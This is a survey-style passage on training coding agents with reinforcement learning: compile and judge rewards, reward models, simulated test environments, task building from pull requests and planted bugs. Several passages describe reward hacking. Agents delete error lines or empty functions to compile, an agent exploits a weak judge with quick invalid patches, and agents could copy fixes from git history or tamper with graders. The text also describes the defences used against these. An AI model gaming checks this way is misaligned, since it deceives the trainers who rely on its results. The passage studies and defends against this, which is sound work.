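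Li, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Signal Reshaping for GRPO in Weak-Feedback Agentic Code Repair*, trained an agent on build failures from an internal company system, where they had no tests to run. They reject text similarity on principle and instead start with a compiler, which translates source code into a form a computer can run. An attempt gets 0 if it doesn't compile, 0.5 if it only compiles, and 1 if a language model also judges it equivalent to the developer's repair.

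The judge matters because an agent can make code compile without fixing it, by deleting the line that causes the error or replacing a function with an empty one. When Li and colleagues rewarded compilation alone, the share of attempts that compiled rose sharply and then fell back, while the share of correct repairs didn't improve. With their full method, correct repairs rose from 38.5% to 53.5%. The reward accounts for only part of that gain, because the method also includes other changes, such as giving more weight to useful steps and excluding attempts that failed because of faulty equipment. They counted a repair as correct if it was equivalent to the developer's, which is a weaker check than passing a set of tests.

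Li and colleagues found another problem with using developers' patches as the reference. Developers often combine a fix with new features or tidying up, and only a small part of the change removes the error. The researchers cut each repair down to the part that was needed and checked that it still compiled. SWE-RL compares attempts with the whole patch, so a model that makes only the necessary change gets a lower reward for leaving out everything else the contributor did.

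### Predicting the test results

A reward model can also learn to judge an attempt without comparing it with the reference patch. *SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2025) trained one on records of agents' work, each labelled with whether the agent's patch passed the tests. Given a new record, the model estimates the probability that the agent solved the problem.

Shum and colleagues then trained agents with different rewards. On SWE-bench Verified, the agent trained with test results alone reached 51.8%, and the one trained with test results plus the reward model's score reached 54.8%. The agent trained with the reward model alone improved faster at first but did worse later. On four other benchmarks, the agents trained with only tests or only the reward model finished within 1.3 points of each other.

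This is the most direct evidence that a reward without test runs can compete with one that uses them, but the reward model has to be well calibrated, which means that its scores match how often attempts are correct. For example, when a well-calibrated model gives scores of 0.9, about nine in ten of those attempts are correct. Shum and colleagues compared two reward models that were almost equally useful for picking the best of several attempts. Training went smoothly with one but collapsed with the other, which was poorly calibrated. On SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers several programming languages, an agent trained with a poorly calibrated reward model scored 21.0%, compared with 33.0% for an agent trained with a well-calibrated one.

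Their agents still worked in real containers, but *SWE-World* (Sun, Song and colleagues, 2026) replaced those too. An agent in SWE-World reads, searches and edits real files, which doesn't require a working installation of the project. When it tries to run a program, a language model predicts the output, including any errors. When it submits a patch, a second model reads the tests, predicts which would pass and writes a report. This model gives a reward of 1 only if it predicts that all the required tests would pass. Both models are given the reference patch, which the agent can't see.

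Sun and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, which resolved 6.2% of SWE-bench Verified. They first fine-tuned it on 5,700 successful trajectories that stronger models had produced inside SWE-World, which raised the score to 52.0%. Reinforcement learning inside SWE-World then raised it to 55.0%. When the second model picked the best of eight attempts, the score was 68.2%. They measured all of these scores by running the real tests.

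Nearly all of the improvement in the agent itself came from imitating stronger models, and reinforcement learning added only 3 points. Sun and colleagues tested whether the imitation stage needed real containers. Training on trajectories collected in SWE-World gave a score of 52.2%, and training on the same number from real containers gave 51.4%, so the simulated environment seems to have been good enough for imitation. They did not run the same comparison for reinforcement learning, where an error in the reward can do more harm.

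The simulation makes many errors. A strong agent resolved 68.4% of the benchmark when given real output from its programs, 60.2% with predictions from the larger of the two simulators, and 55.2% with predictions from the smaller one, which Sun and colleagues used in training. The reward model they used agreed with the real tests 75.4% of the time, and of the patches it approved, about 22% failed.

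An agent can learn to exploit such errors, which is called reward hacking. In one run, Sun and colleagues used a less accurate reward model that gave its verdict without reasoning first. After about 20 steps, the agent's trajectories became much shorter because it had learned that quick, invalid patches could still get the reward. Training was stable with the reward model that reasoned before giving a verdict.

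SWE-World also depends on execution at an earlier stage, since both of its models were trained on the output of real containers. Sun and colleagues collected 16,600 new problems without checking whether the projects would build, but they used these only for the imitation stage. For reinforcement learning, they used problems from three existing collections that already had containers. Their results don't yet show that an agent can learn by reinforcement from projects that nobody can run, where a simulator would be most useful.

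### The return to tests

Developers with enough computing power have gone back to running the code. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), a survey, lists similarity rewards mainly for tasks with nothing complete to run, such as finishing a partial line of code or describing a program in words. NVIDIA also uses tests to train its later models. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reports that training a model to repair code in a single answer also makes it a better agent, but adds a separate stage in which agents work in real environments and are rewarded based on tests. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) has a stage called "SWE-RL", in which each attempt runs in its own container and the reward depends only on whether the patch passes the tests.

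## How do tests turn merged pull requests into tasks for an agent?

Many merged pull requests include tests as well as a fix, so a trainer can check an agent's attempt by running those tests instead of comparing it with the merged patch. Running them requires an executable environment, which is a packaged copy of the project as it was at the time of the pull request. In it, an agent can read files, run commands and try out its changes.

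### Building a task

Most builders follow roughly the procedure that produced SWE-bench:

1. Split the pull request into two patches, one for the program and one for the tests.
2. Check out the project as it was just before the merge.
3. Install the packages that this version needs, and save the result as a container image.
4. Add the new tests and run the test suite on the old program.
5. Apply the reference patch and run the same tests again.
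6. Compare the two runs. Tests that failed before and pass now are fail-to-pass tests, which show whether the fault is gone. Tests that passed both times are pass-to-pass tests, which show whether the rest of the program still works. Discard the pull request if it has no fail-to-pass test.
7. Take out the reference patch, the new tests and the project's later history.

*SWE-Next* (Liang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) runs the tests on the main branch just before and just after the merge, so that the pull request is the only difference between the two runs. It also discards any pull request that makes a passing test fail.

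The last step matters because a copy of a Git repository normally contains its whole history, so an agent could find the commit that fixed the issue and copy the answer. To prevent this, Song, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Master*, disabled `git log` and `git show`, two common commands for reading past commits. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on the first open model from the company Reflection, describes deleting the later commits from the image, along with other files that could reveal the fix. Deletion seems safer, since other Git commands can also read a stored commit. Network access is another possible leak. Song and colleagues left it on so that agents could install packages, but an agent could also download a later release of the project, which would contain the fix.

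### One task, from attempt to reward

With the username bug in Django, for example, the agent receives Grosse's report and the old code, but not the new tests. When the agent submits its work, a program scores it by extracting the changes as a patch, applying the patch to a clean copy of the project, adding the hidden tests and running them.

The table shows the result for four possible attempts. For simplicity, it treats each requirement as a separate test.

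| Attempt | Rejects the line break in ASCII names | Rejects the line break in Unicode names | Still accepts ordinary names | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The merged fix, `^` with `\Z`, in both validators | Pass | Pass | Pass | 1 |
| Grosse's version, `\A` with `\Z`, in both validators | Pass | Pass | Pass | 1 |
| `\Z` in the ASCII validator only | Pass | Fail | Pass | 0 |
| Reject every username | Pass | Pass | Fail | 0 |

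Grosse's version gets the full reward here, although it lost points for its wording under SWE-RL's similarity reward. The half-finished fix gets no reward, even though it looks much like the merged one. The last attempt removes the reported fault by making the validator useless, which is why pass-to-pass tests are necessary.

Song and colleagues define the reward for a patch $\hat p$ in this all-or-nothing way:

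$$R(\hat p) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if every test in } U_{\text{fail}} \cup U_{\text{pass}} \text{ passes} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $U_{\text{fail}}$ is the set of fail-to-pass tests and $U_{\text{pass}}$ is the set of pass-to-pass tests.

A trainer can use this score to select trajectories for supervised fine-tuning or as a reward in reinforcement learning. For reinforcement learning, *GLM-5* (2026), a report by Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University on a large open model, compares each attempt's reward with the average for its group, as SWE-RL does, but without dividing by the standard deviation. If two of eight attempts pass, the mean reward is 0.25, so each successful attempt gets an advantage of +0.75 and each of the others gets −0.25. If all eight pass or all eight fail, the model learns nothing from the task. Trainers therefore look for tasks that the model solves only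 some of the time, and these can be scarce. When Song and colleagues had two strong models attempt each of their tasks between 3 and 12 times, the models solved most tasks either every time or never.

### SWE-Gym and its 491 trajectories

Pan, Wang and colleagues built SWE-Gym, which they describe in *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym* (2024) as the first public training environment that combines real GitHub issues with runnable tests. Later systems score far higher than the 2024 models they used, but many later projects have used the same method.

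SWE-Gym started with 64,689 issues, along with their patches and tests, from 358 popular Python repositories. Making all of these runnable would have taken too much work, so the researchers chose 11 repositories that had many issues and weren't in SWE-bench. They worked out the dependencies for each version of a project from its configuration files, automated test scripts and documentation. They then checked that more tests passed with the reference patch than with the old code. This left 2,438 tasks. The process took about 200 hours of the researchers' time, or roughly five minutes per task, and 10,000 hours of processor time. The container images take up 6 terabytes.

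Nearly a third of the tasks come from pandas, a data-analysis library. The average reference patch edits 70 lines in 2.5 files, compared with 33 lines in 1.7 files for SWE-bench. Models do worse on these tasks than on SWE-bench.

Pan and colleagues then had two commercial models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, attempt the tasks as agents. They kept a trajectory only if the final patch passed the tests. This produced 491 trajectories, averaging about 19 turns each, across 294 tasks. Their computing budget, not the supply of tasks, limited this number. They fine-tuned three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder-Instruct on these trajectories, with the following resolve rates.

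| Model | Verified, before | Verified, after | Lite, before | Lite, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 1.8% | 10.6% | 1.0% | 10.0% |
| 14B | 4.0% | 16.4% | 2.7% | 12.7% |
| 32B | 7.0% | 20.6% | 3.0% | 15.3% |

Part of the gain probably came from the models learning to work as agents at all. Before training, the 14B model ended 44.9% of its attempts on SWE-bench Verified without changing any code, compared with 14.5% afterwards. The 7B model repeated the same action three times in a row on 39.6% of the problems before training and 21.0% afterwards. The 32B model, however, got stuck less often on SWE-bench Verified but left the code unchanged more often.

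People wrote the issues, the original code and the tests, but GPT-4o and Claude wrote the reasoning, commands and edits that Qwen learned to reproduce in all 491 trajectories. Pan and colleagues used the human-written reference patches only to validate the tests, not as examples for Qwen to imitate. They knew where the training code came from and chose it on purpose, so this isn't agent-code contamination. But it does mean that training on agent-written code was already a standard method before agents had written many merged pull requests. Later projects used newer models as teachers. Song and colleagues used MiniMax-M2 and GLM-4.6, and Liang and colleagues used Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5-mini.

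### Learning from its own successes

Pan and colleagues also tested whether the model could learn from its own successful attempts. Their fine-tuned 32B model tried each task six times, which gave 868 more trajectories that passed the tests. They trained the original model on these and the 491 from the commercial models. The retrained model scored 8.7% on SWE-bench Lite, down from 15.3% with the 491 alone.

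The results were slightly better with MoatlessTools, a system that guides the model through fixed steps. The 7B model's score on SWE-bench Lite rose from 7.0% to 10.0% over two rounds of training on its own successes. The 32B model improved from 19.0% to 19.7% in the first round and not at all in the second. These experiments used one simple training method, so self-training might still work with a better one. But they show that adding trajectories that pass the tests can make a model worse.

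Keeping every attempt that passes the tests overrepresents easy tasks in the training data. If a model solves an easy task in 25 of 30 attempts and a hard one only once, the easy task contributes 25 times as many examples. In the MoatlessTools experiments, Pan and colleagues found that keeping at most two successes per task worked slightly better than keeping all of them. They preferred the successes that took the fewest rounds.

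The unsuccessful attempts were useful too. Pan and colleagues trained a separate model, the verifier, on 1,318 successful and 1,318 unsuccessful trajectories. It reads a trajectory and predicts whether the agent solved the problem by answering yes or no. Its score comes from the probabilities it gives to the two answers:

$$r = \frac{P(\text{yes})}{P(\text{yes}) + P(\text{no})}$$

When the agent made 16 attempts at each problem and the verifier picked one, the resolve rate on SWE-bench Verified rose from 20.6% to 32.0%. At least one attempt was correct for 42.8% of the problems, so the verifier achieved about half of the possible improvement. The verifier worked best when trained on attempts by both the commercial models and the agent. When it was trained only on the commercial models' attempts, the resolve rate levelled off at around 22%.

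### Why so few pull requests become tasks

SWE-Gym's builders chose projects by hand, while Liang and colleagues used a program to try a much wider range. They started with 3,971 Python repositories, filtered out changes that were too large or didn't touch Python code, and ran the tests on 102,582 pairs of versions from before and after a merge. They kept 2,308 tasks, or 2.2% of the pairs, from 311 repositories.

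Setup failed for 2.5% of the pairs, and another 20.8% failed while the tests were running. For 74.5%, the tests ran but the results were no better after the merge. For example, Liang and colleagues tried 294 changes to Black, a tool that formats Python code, and got no tasks. One change, which made Black preserve a file's line endings, may have been good, but none of the tests that ran on both versions went from failing to passing. The collection therefore favors projects whose contributors write a test for each bug they fix, and it leaves out most other merged work.

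Liang and colleagues estimate that storing a separate image for each of the 102,582 pairs would take 30.8 terabytes. Dependencies usually change more slowly than code, so the team built one environment for each repository and quarter of the year, and added the exact version of the code when a task started. If the shared environment didn't work for a particular version, they built a separate one. This cut storage to 639 gigabytes, and the whole run took 30 hours.

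Other teams got more tasks by automating more of the work or by accepting more kinds of code change as sources. *SWE-rebench* (2025) introduced an automatic pipeline that continually adds new tasks, partly to test models on problems too recent to be in their training data. *SWE-rebench V2* (2026) extended this to 20 programming languages. Jain, Singh and colleagues (2025) built *R2E-Gym* from ordinary commits, which need not have an issue or tests. They generated tests for commits that had no suitable ones, and a language model wrote each problem description from the code change and the output of the failing tests.

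| Collection | Source | Tasks | Repositories | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Gym, Pan and colleagues | Pull requests with issues | 2,438 | 11 | Researchers set up the environments |
| R2E-Gym, Jain and colleagues | Commits | 8,135, of which 4,578 are from outside SWE-bench's repositories | 10 for the smaller set | Partly manual setup, with generated tests where needed and model-written descriptions |
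| *SWE-rebench* | GitHub issues and their fixes | About 21,300, by Liang and colleagues' count | About 3,460 | Automatic pipeline |
| *SWE-rebench V2* | Pull requests | 32,079 with issues, and over 120,000 without the issue requirement | 3,617 for the tasks with issues | Automatic pipeline for 20 languages, with no manual checking |
| SWE-Next, Liang and colleagues | Merged pull requests | 2,308 | 311 | Automatic pipeline with shared environments |

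Model-written descriptions seem to work about as well as real issues. When Jain and colleagues trained on 400 trajectories from each type of task, the resolve rates on SWE-bench Verified were 27.8% for the model-written descriptions and 28.0% for the real issues.

Comparing the quality of two collections is harder. Jain and colleagues' 32B model reached 34.4% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 20.6% for SWE-Gym's, but they trained it on 3,321 trajectories, while SWE-Gym's was trained on 491. In Jain and colleagues' experiments, more trajectories helped the 14B model until around 800, while the 32B model was still making small gains at 3,200.

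Liang and colleagues report that SWE-Next's tasks produce better agents than R2E-Gym's. Their 14B model scored 30.0% on SWE-bench Verified, against 26.8% for the R2E-Gym model, but it also learned from newer and stronger teachers. When they trained 7B models on 400 trajectories from each set, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the teacher for both, the scores were 8.2% and 7.8%, a difference of two problems out of 500. For 7B models trained on the full sets, they list 17.4% for SWE-Next and 14.4% for R2E-Gym, but Jain and colleagues reported 19.0% for their own R2E-Gym model. The case for SWE-Next's stricter filter is therefore weak, although SWE-Next clearly saves time and storage.

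### Test-based training in recent models

In *GLM-5*, the mid-training data included the text of about 10 million pairs of issues and pull requests. For reinforcement learning, the team built more than 10,000 executable environments from thousands of repositories in nine languages: Python, Java, Go, C, C++, JavaScript, TypeScript, PHP and Ruby.

The team first used rules and language models to select genuine, well-written issues, and sorted them into bug fixes, new features, reorganised code and other work. For each project, an automatic pipeline then examined how dependencies are installed, built an environment and generated the commands to run the tests. Projects report test results in many formats, so a language model wrote a small program for each project to read its output. The pipeline then used the results to identify the fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass tests.

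At this scale, some environments crash for reasons unrelated to the agent. If a crash counted as a failed attempt, training would push the model away from work that may have been correct. *GLM-5* describes discarding these attempts. If more than half of the group remains, copies of the valid attempts replace the discarded ones. Otherwise, the whole group is discarded. A group of eight is kept if three attempts crash but discarded if four do.

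Slow attempts are another problem. An agent may take so long on one task that the trainers update the model several times before the attempt ends, so the early part of the trajectory comes from an outdated version. *GLM-5* describes discarding attempts that began too many versions ago. Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues (2025), in *INTELLECT-3*, set the limit at eight versions. They allowed up to 200 turns per task, and their system held more than 20,000 images with repositories already installed. The reward depended on whether the right tests went from failing to passing, and they did not reuse tasks that the model solved every time.

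*GLM-5*'s final benchmark scores reflect all of the model's training, so they don't show how much the tests contributed. Song and colleagues measured that more directly with a smaller model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, using tasks from four existing collections. After fine-tuning on filtered trajectories, the model resolved 57.8% of SWE-bench Verified, and reinforcement learning with real tests raised this to 61.4%. That 3.6-point gain is close to the 3 points Sun and colleagues got with simulated tests, although their model started from a lower score. In both cases, most of the improvement came from imitating stronger models.

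The filtering also changed which tasks the model learned from. Song and colleagues' teacher models produced at least one successful attempt for 71% of the R2E-Gym tasks, 65% of the tasks taken from SWE-rebench and 44% of the SWE-Gym tasks. The remaining tasks provided no examples to imitate, even if their human fixes were useful.

For Beam, agents also built the environments. An agent read the old code, the patches and the project's configuration, installed the dependencies, wrote a grading program and revised its work until everything ran. The team then checked independently that the grader failed on the old code and passed with the reference change. The task pool also included public tasks from SWE-Gym, R2E-Gym and SWE-rebench V2, and tasks bought from outside companies.

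### When the tests give the wrong answer

A task can pass every check in this procedure and still score attempts that differ from the reference patch incorrectly, because the procedure confirms only that the tests fail on the old code and pass with the reference patch.

OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified found many tests that reject correct work. The auditors examined 138 problems that models often failed, and at least 59.4% had flawed tests or descriptions. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests depended on details of the solution that the issue didn't give. For example, the tests for one task from Pylint, a tool that checks Python code for errors, import a function called `get_annotation`. The issue doesn't mention that name, so a correct fix that uses any other name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behavior that the issue didn't describe, which can happen when one pull request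 does several things and the task description covers only one.

The 59.4% figure covers only problems that OpenAI chose because models often failed them, and a faulty test is one reason they might fail. OpenAI found 82 flawed problems, so at least 16% of all 500 in the benchmark are flawed. The audit provides little evidence about tests that accept wrong patches, since those make a problem easier to pass and so less likely to be chosen. In a second audit in 2026, OpenAI found flaws in about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a newer and harder benchmark built in the same way.

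Both figures come from benchmarks, so they don't measure the error rate in the collections used for training. But there is little reason to expect those collections to have fewer errors, since they rely on the same kind of mined tests, and experts had already removed many defective problems from SWE-bench Verified.

The effect on training depends on the kind of error. If a test requires a function name that the task doesn't mention, nearly every attempt fails, and the model learns nothing from a group with no successes. If the model has memorized enough of the project's code to use the right name, training rewards that memorization. If a test rejects only some correct fixes, training pushes the model away from those and towards whatever resembles the original solution. A test that accepts wrong patches does more direct harm, because it rewards them. For example, if the Django tests had covered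 only the ASCII validator, the half-finished fix would have received a reward of 1.

Trainers have tried to correct both kinds of error. *GLM-5* describes adding missing requirements to the task so that a solution can match the tests. The Beam team used language models to look for faults. Some checked whether a solver could work out every tested requirement from the description and the visible code. The team ran each of these checks three times and removed the task if any run gave a negative verdict. An agent then looked for reasonable solutions that the tests would reject, and wrote and ran one where practical. Another agent listed the requirements before seeing the tests, then tried to write incomplete patches that would pass. The models can make mistakes too, so removing tasks after a single negative verdict probably discarded some sound ones.

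The team also ran the grader in a separate environment so that an agent couldn't pass by tampering with its own environment. During training, another model examined each patch that passed the tests, and if it concluded that the agent had cheated, the reward was zero.

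## Why plant bugs instead of collecting merged fixes?

Few merged pull requests can become test-based tasks, because most don't make a failing test pass. But a working project already has many tests that pass. If an edit makes one of them fail, the edit is a bug, the test detects it, and the original code is a known solution. *SWE-smith* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025) used this to reverse the usual order of work, building one environment for each project and then planting hundreds of bugs in it.

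### One environment, many bugs

Yang and colleagues started from the 5,000 most downloaded Python packages and dropped those with fewer than 1,000 GitHub stars, along with the 12 repositories in SWE-bench. A Claude-based agent installed the latest version of each remaining project and ran its tests. One of the researchers then checked the installation and kept the project if more than 80% of its tests passed. This took about 20 hours of human work for 128 repositories.

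They made bugs in five ways:

- **Modifying a function.** A language model, mainly OpenAI's o3-mini, received a working function and instructions to add a subtle logical error, such as starting a loop at 1 instead of 0.
- **Rewriting a function.** The model saw only the function's name, inputs and description, and tried to write it correctly. Yang and colleagues kept its failures.
- **Mechanical edits.** A program converted a function or class into a syntax tree, which represents the structure of the code, and applied one of 13 changes. For example, it could delete a loop, change a plus to a minus, or swap the two branches of an if/else statement.
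- **Combining bugs.** A program merged several bugs that already worked, from the same file or from neighbouring files.
- **Undoing a pull request.** The model received a merged patch and the current version of each file it had changed, and rewrote the files without the change.

The username bug shows how the last method works, although SWE-smith doesn't include Django. Undoing that fix would mean turning `\Z` back into `$` in today's code, and the test for a trailing line break would then fail. Git can reverse a patch without a model, but this usually failed because later changes had moved the surrounding code. To check the method, Yang and colleagues tried to recreate 100 of SWE-bench's Django tasks and recovered 92, of which 84 broke exactly the same tests as the originals.

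A candidate became a task if it broke at least one passing test and the tests finished within two minutes. The difficulty scores come from a model trained on human ratings of SWE-bench problems, where 1 is easy, 5 is medium and 9 is hard.

| Method | Candidates that broke a test | Tasks | Cost per candidate | Average difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modifying a function | 56.0% | 17,887 | 0.38 cents | 3.3 |
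| Rewriting a function | 35.0% | 4,173 | 3.93 cents | 5.3 |
| Mechanical edits | 40.2% | 15,641 | None | 3.6 |
| Combining bugs | 96.9% | 10,092 | None | 5.7 |
| Undoing a pull request | 33.8% | 2,344 | 5.53 cents | 4.9 |
| All | 50.1% | 50,137 | | |

Yang and colleagues describe the tasks as about as hard as SWE-bench's, which have an average difficulty score of 5.0, but this is true for only three of the methods. Modified functions and mechanical edits make up two thirds of the collection and score well below 5.0.

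### What it costs

All the tasks from one project share an image, so the collection takes up 295 gigabytes. Yang and colleagues estimate that a separate image for every task would have needed 50 to 150 terabytes. Building the environments, making the bugs and writing the issue texts cost $1,360.

They also compared the two approaches on Flask, a small web framework. SWE-bench's builders had gotten 11 tasks from 2,434 of its pull requests, after an estimated 38 hours of human work. Planting bugs in Flask produced 267 tasks and took 10 minutes of setup, 37 minutes of computing and $2.47.

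The planted bugs also broke 89% of Flask's tests at least once, while the 11 real tasks broke 7%. Contributors usually add a test along with code that already works, and careful projects don't merge changes that break it. Most tests therefore never fail in the merged record, and an agent trained only on it gets little practice with the behavior those tests check.

### Writing the issue

A planted bug has no bug report, so a language model writes one. It receives the change that caused the bug, the code of one failing test and the output of the test run. It is told to describe how to reproduce the problem without explaining its cause or mentioning the test. It also imitates the style of a randomly chosen issue from SWE-bench Verified, including any rambling. This makes the training issues resemble those in the benchmark that Yang and colleagues later used to evaluate their agent, though it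 doesn't reveal solutions. They generated issues for about 10,000 of the bugs.

SWE-smith's tasks, unlike those built from merged pull requests, have no hidden tests. The failing tests stay in the repository, where an agent can find and run them. Yang and colleagues say this makes the tasks unsuitable as a benchmark. Having the tests also makes the tasks easier than they would be for a developer who has only the bug report.

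### What the agent learned

Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 8,686 of the tasks and succeeded in 36% of its 17,906 attempts. Yang and colleagues kept at most three successes per task so that easy tasks wouldn't dominate, then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-Instruct-32B on the resulting 5,016 trajectories. The fine-tuned model's resolve rate on SWE-bench Verified rose from about 7% to 40.2% with a single attempt per problem, which was then the best result for a model with public weights. Claude scored 58.2%. The often-quoted figure of 50,000 tasks is the size of the whole collection, and the model learned from only a small part of it.

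To find out which bugs were most useful for training, Yang and colleagues trained a 7B model on 507 trajectories from each of four methods. The model scored 9.2% with undone pull requests, 8.8% with rewritten functions, 8.6% with mechanical edits and 5.7% with modified functions. The margins of error are about 1.5 to 1.8 points, so the first three are effectively tied. Most of the modified functions contained simple mistakes, such as two swapped variables, even though the instructions suggested a range of errors. But mechanical edits were nearly as easy to fix and worked much better, so easiness alone can't explain why modified functions did poorly. In a separate test, harder tasks didn't reliably train better models.

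The source of the issue text made less difference. Models trained on 259 trajectories each scored 7.8% with the original human issues, 7.7% with model-written ones, 7.3% with the code and output of a failing test, and 6.4% with fixed templates. But the model trained with failing tests tried to reproduce the bug less often, on 127 of the 500 benchmark problems, compared with 379 for the model trained on model-written issues.

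Variety across projects also helped. Yang and colleagues drew 700 trajectories from 4, 25, 50 or 100 repositories, and each doubling of the number of repositories raised scores by roughly the same amount.

### What still comes from the merged record

SWE-smith still relies on repositories and tests that projects built up through years of accepted changes. A project with few tests produces few tasks, because its tests miss most planted bugs. The 2,344 pull requests that SWE-smith undid also come directly from that history of accepted changes.

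Almost none of the tasks have a problem statement written by a person. Only 708 of the undone pull requests have a linked issue, which is 1.4% of all the tasks. Most tasks also lack a human fix. The known solution is the code that was there before the bug was planted, and people may well have written it, though not as a repair for that bug. Qwen learned to imitate repairs written by Claude.

### A model that plants its own bugs

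SWE-smith's bugs don't change as the agent improves. In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025) had one model both plant and repair bugs. Unlike the original SWE-RL, which Yuxiang Wei also led, this method runs tests instead of comparing patches.

The model starts with a container holding a project and its dependencies. It has to work out how to run the tests, then write a patch that adds a bug and a second patch that removes or weakens the tests that would catch it. A program checks that the bug breaks tests, that the second patch hides some of the failures, and that every file changed by the first patch contributes to the bug.

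The same model then tries to repair the project. Instead of an issue, it sees the second patch in reverse, which shows what the missing tests require. It can't look up the original code because a program has deleted the Git history. A repair earns +1 if all the tests pass and −1 otherwise. The reward for planting the bug depends on *s*, the share of repair attempts that succeed:

$$r = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if the bug fails the checks} \\ -0.8 & \text{if } s = 0 \text{ or } s = 1 \\ 1 - 1.8s & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

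A bug that the model repairs one time in ten earns a reward of 0.82, and one that it repairs half the time earns 0.1. Failed repairs can become new tasks, in which the model has to fix both the original bug and its own mistakes.

Wei and colleagues started from a 32B version of Meta's Code World Model that had not yet gone through reinforcement learning. Self-play raised its resolve rate by 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified and 7.8 points on SWE-bench Pro, although the training included no written issues. A reward that only checked whether a planted bug was valid worked almost as well as the more elaborate one. The instructions for planting bugs mattered more. When simply asked for bugs, the model settled on trivial one-line changes. It learned more when told to remove large pieces of code, and most when it also reversed old changes from the project's history. The best version therefore still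 used the record of past changes, and all versions needed the project's own tests.

### Do planted bugs train as well as real ones?

The best results for planted bugs usually come from larger training sets. In *SWE-Synth*, Pham, Phan and colleagues (2025) had Qwen2.5-Coder-32B rewrite functions and classes in seven of SWE-Gym's repositories, and kept 9,459 versions that failed a test. A 14B model trained on successful repairs of these bugs resolved 15.3% of SWE-bench Lite, compared with 13% for one trained on SWE-Gym's real bugs. But SWE-Gym has only about a quarter as many bugs, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the kind of bug from that of the amount of data.

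Pham and colleagues also ran comparisons at equal sizes, using SWE-bench Lite and 317 real bugs from the BugsInPy collection. The table lists these comparisons with the closest equivalent from SWE-smith.

| Training data | Tested on | Planted bugs | Real bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, 507 trajectories, 7B | SWE-bench Verified | 8.8% (rewritten functions) | 9.2% (undone pull requests) |
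| Pham and colleagues, 1,000 trajectories, 14B | SWE-bench Lite | 11.7% | 11.3% |
| Pham and colleagues, 1,000 trajectories, 14B | BugsInPy | 17.7% | 19.6% |
| Pham and colleagues, 230 bugs, at most one trajectory each, 14B | SWE-bench Lite | 9.7% | 12.0% |
| Pham and colleagues, 230 bugs, at most one trajectory each, 14B | BugsInPy | 19.2% | 16.1% |

Neither kind of bug consistently gives better results, and the largest gap is 10 problems. The SWE-bench Lite results are especially hard to interpret because neither kind of data raised the 14B model's score much above the 11.0% it had before this training. The undone pull requests in the first row are also only partly real, since a model reversed the patches and wrote the issues.

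Comparisons between projects add little evidence about which approach works better. With 500 trajectories from similar teachers, Yang and colleagues' 32B model scored 28.2% on SWE-bench Verified, about 8 points more than SWE-Gym's but only 0.7 more than R2E-Gym's. Their model also ran in a different agent program from the other two models, which may explain the difference. Liang and colleagues' 7B model, trained on real tasks, scored 17.4% to SWE-smith's 15.2%, but it was trained on nearly twice as many trajectories, and they came from different teachers.

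The strongest result in favor of planted bugs comes from Wei and colleagues' work on self-play. They trained the same starting model in the same containers, either on bugs it made itself or on tasks with human-written or human-curated issues and tests. Self-play scored higher on both benchmarks throughout training. Its main advantage may be the unlimited supply of new bugs, since the model did worse when trained only to repair bugs saved from earlier runs than it did with full self-play. The result therefore doesn't show that each planted bug taught more than a real one.

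At small scales, planted bugs seem to train a model about as well as real ones, provided they aren't trivial. It's less clear whether they cover the same range of problems. Pham and colleagues asked 11 people with Python experience to tell real bugs from planted ones, and the participants were right 55% of the time, only slightly better than guessing. But even if each planted bug looks realistic, the collection can still have too many of one kind.

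Later projects have tried to make the bugs more natural. In *BugPilot* (2025), an agent adds a feature to a project, and any existing test it breaks by accident becomes a task. These bugs were harder for models to fix than SWE-smith's. Other projects use human fixes as a guide. *SWE-at-Scale* (2026) trains its bug-writing models on real fixes in reverse. *SWE-growth* (2026) describes Anchored Self-Play, a method that repeatedly returns to reference examples to keep the invented bugs close to them.

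### Less hidden agent code, more declared model output

Planting bugs reduces the need for new merged pull requests, which are one source of contamination by agent-written code. Liang and colleagues' data runs to December 2025, when agents were already writing many pull requests, so it may include some of their work. A trainer who plants bugs can use a version of the project from before coding agents existed. Yang and colleagues planted 1,276 bugs in a version of SymPy, a mathematics library, from just before 2022, though they chose it because it predated their test problems. Planting bugs in a recent version doesn't give the same protection, because the "correct" code that the agent has to restore may be an agent's work.

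The tradeoff is that the trainer deliberately adds a lot of model-written material. In SWE-smith, models wrote many of the bugs, nearly all of the issues used in training and all 5,016 trajectories. The trainer knows this material is there, unlike with agent-code contamination. Each task's identifier normally includes the method that produced the bug, so a trainer can count, limit or remove the model-written bugs.

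## How much of the merged record did agents write, and can it be recognised?

A pull request has no field that records what wrote the code. Some coding agents sign their work, others leave only a settings file in the project, and developers can turn off many of these signatures. Every count of agent-written code therefore depends on which traces the researchers looked for.

### Four kinds of trace

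The widest search so far, reported in Khosravani and Mockus's *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026), covers more than 180 million repositories on GitHub, GitLab, Bitbucket and smaller hosts. They used snapshots from December 2024, October 2025 and April 2026 of World of Code, the archive that Jahanshahi and Mockus had searched for later fixes. Khosravani and Mockus grouped copies of the same project to avoid double counting, looked for four kinds of trace, and checked 495 matches from the two later snapshots by hand.

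| Trace | Example from December 2024 | Correct matches, October 2025 | Correct matches, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent commits from its own bot account | OpenHands, 7,972 commits | 100% | 100% |
| The commit message contains a set phrase | Replit, 385,668 commits | 75.0% | 90.5% |
| The developer's name has a suffix, such as "(aider)" | Aider, 25,215 commits by 355 developers | 78.9% | 86.8% |
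| The project contains the agent's configuration file, but its commits show almost no sign of the agent | Cursor, 28,909 projects | Not checked | 92.0% |

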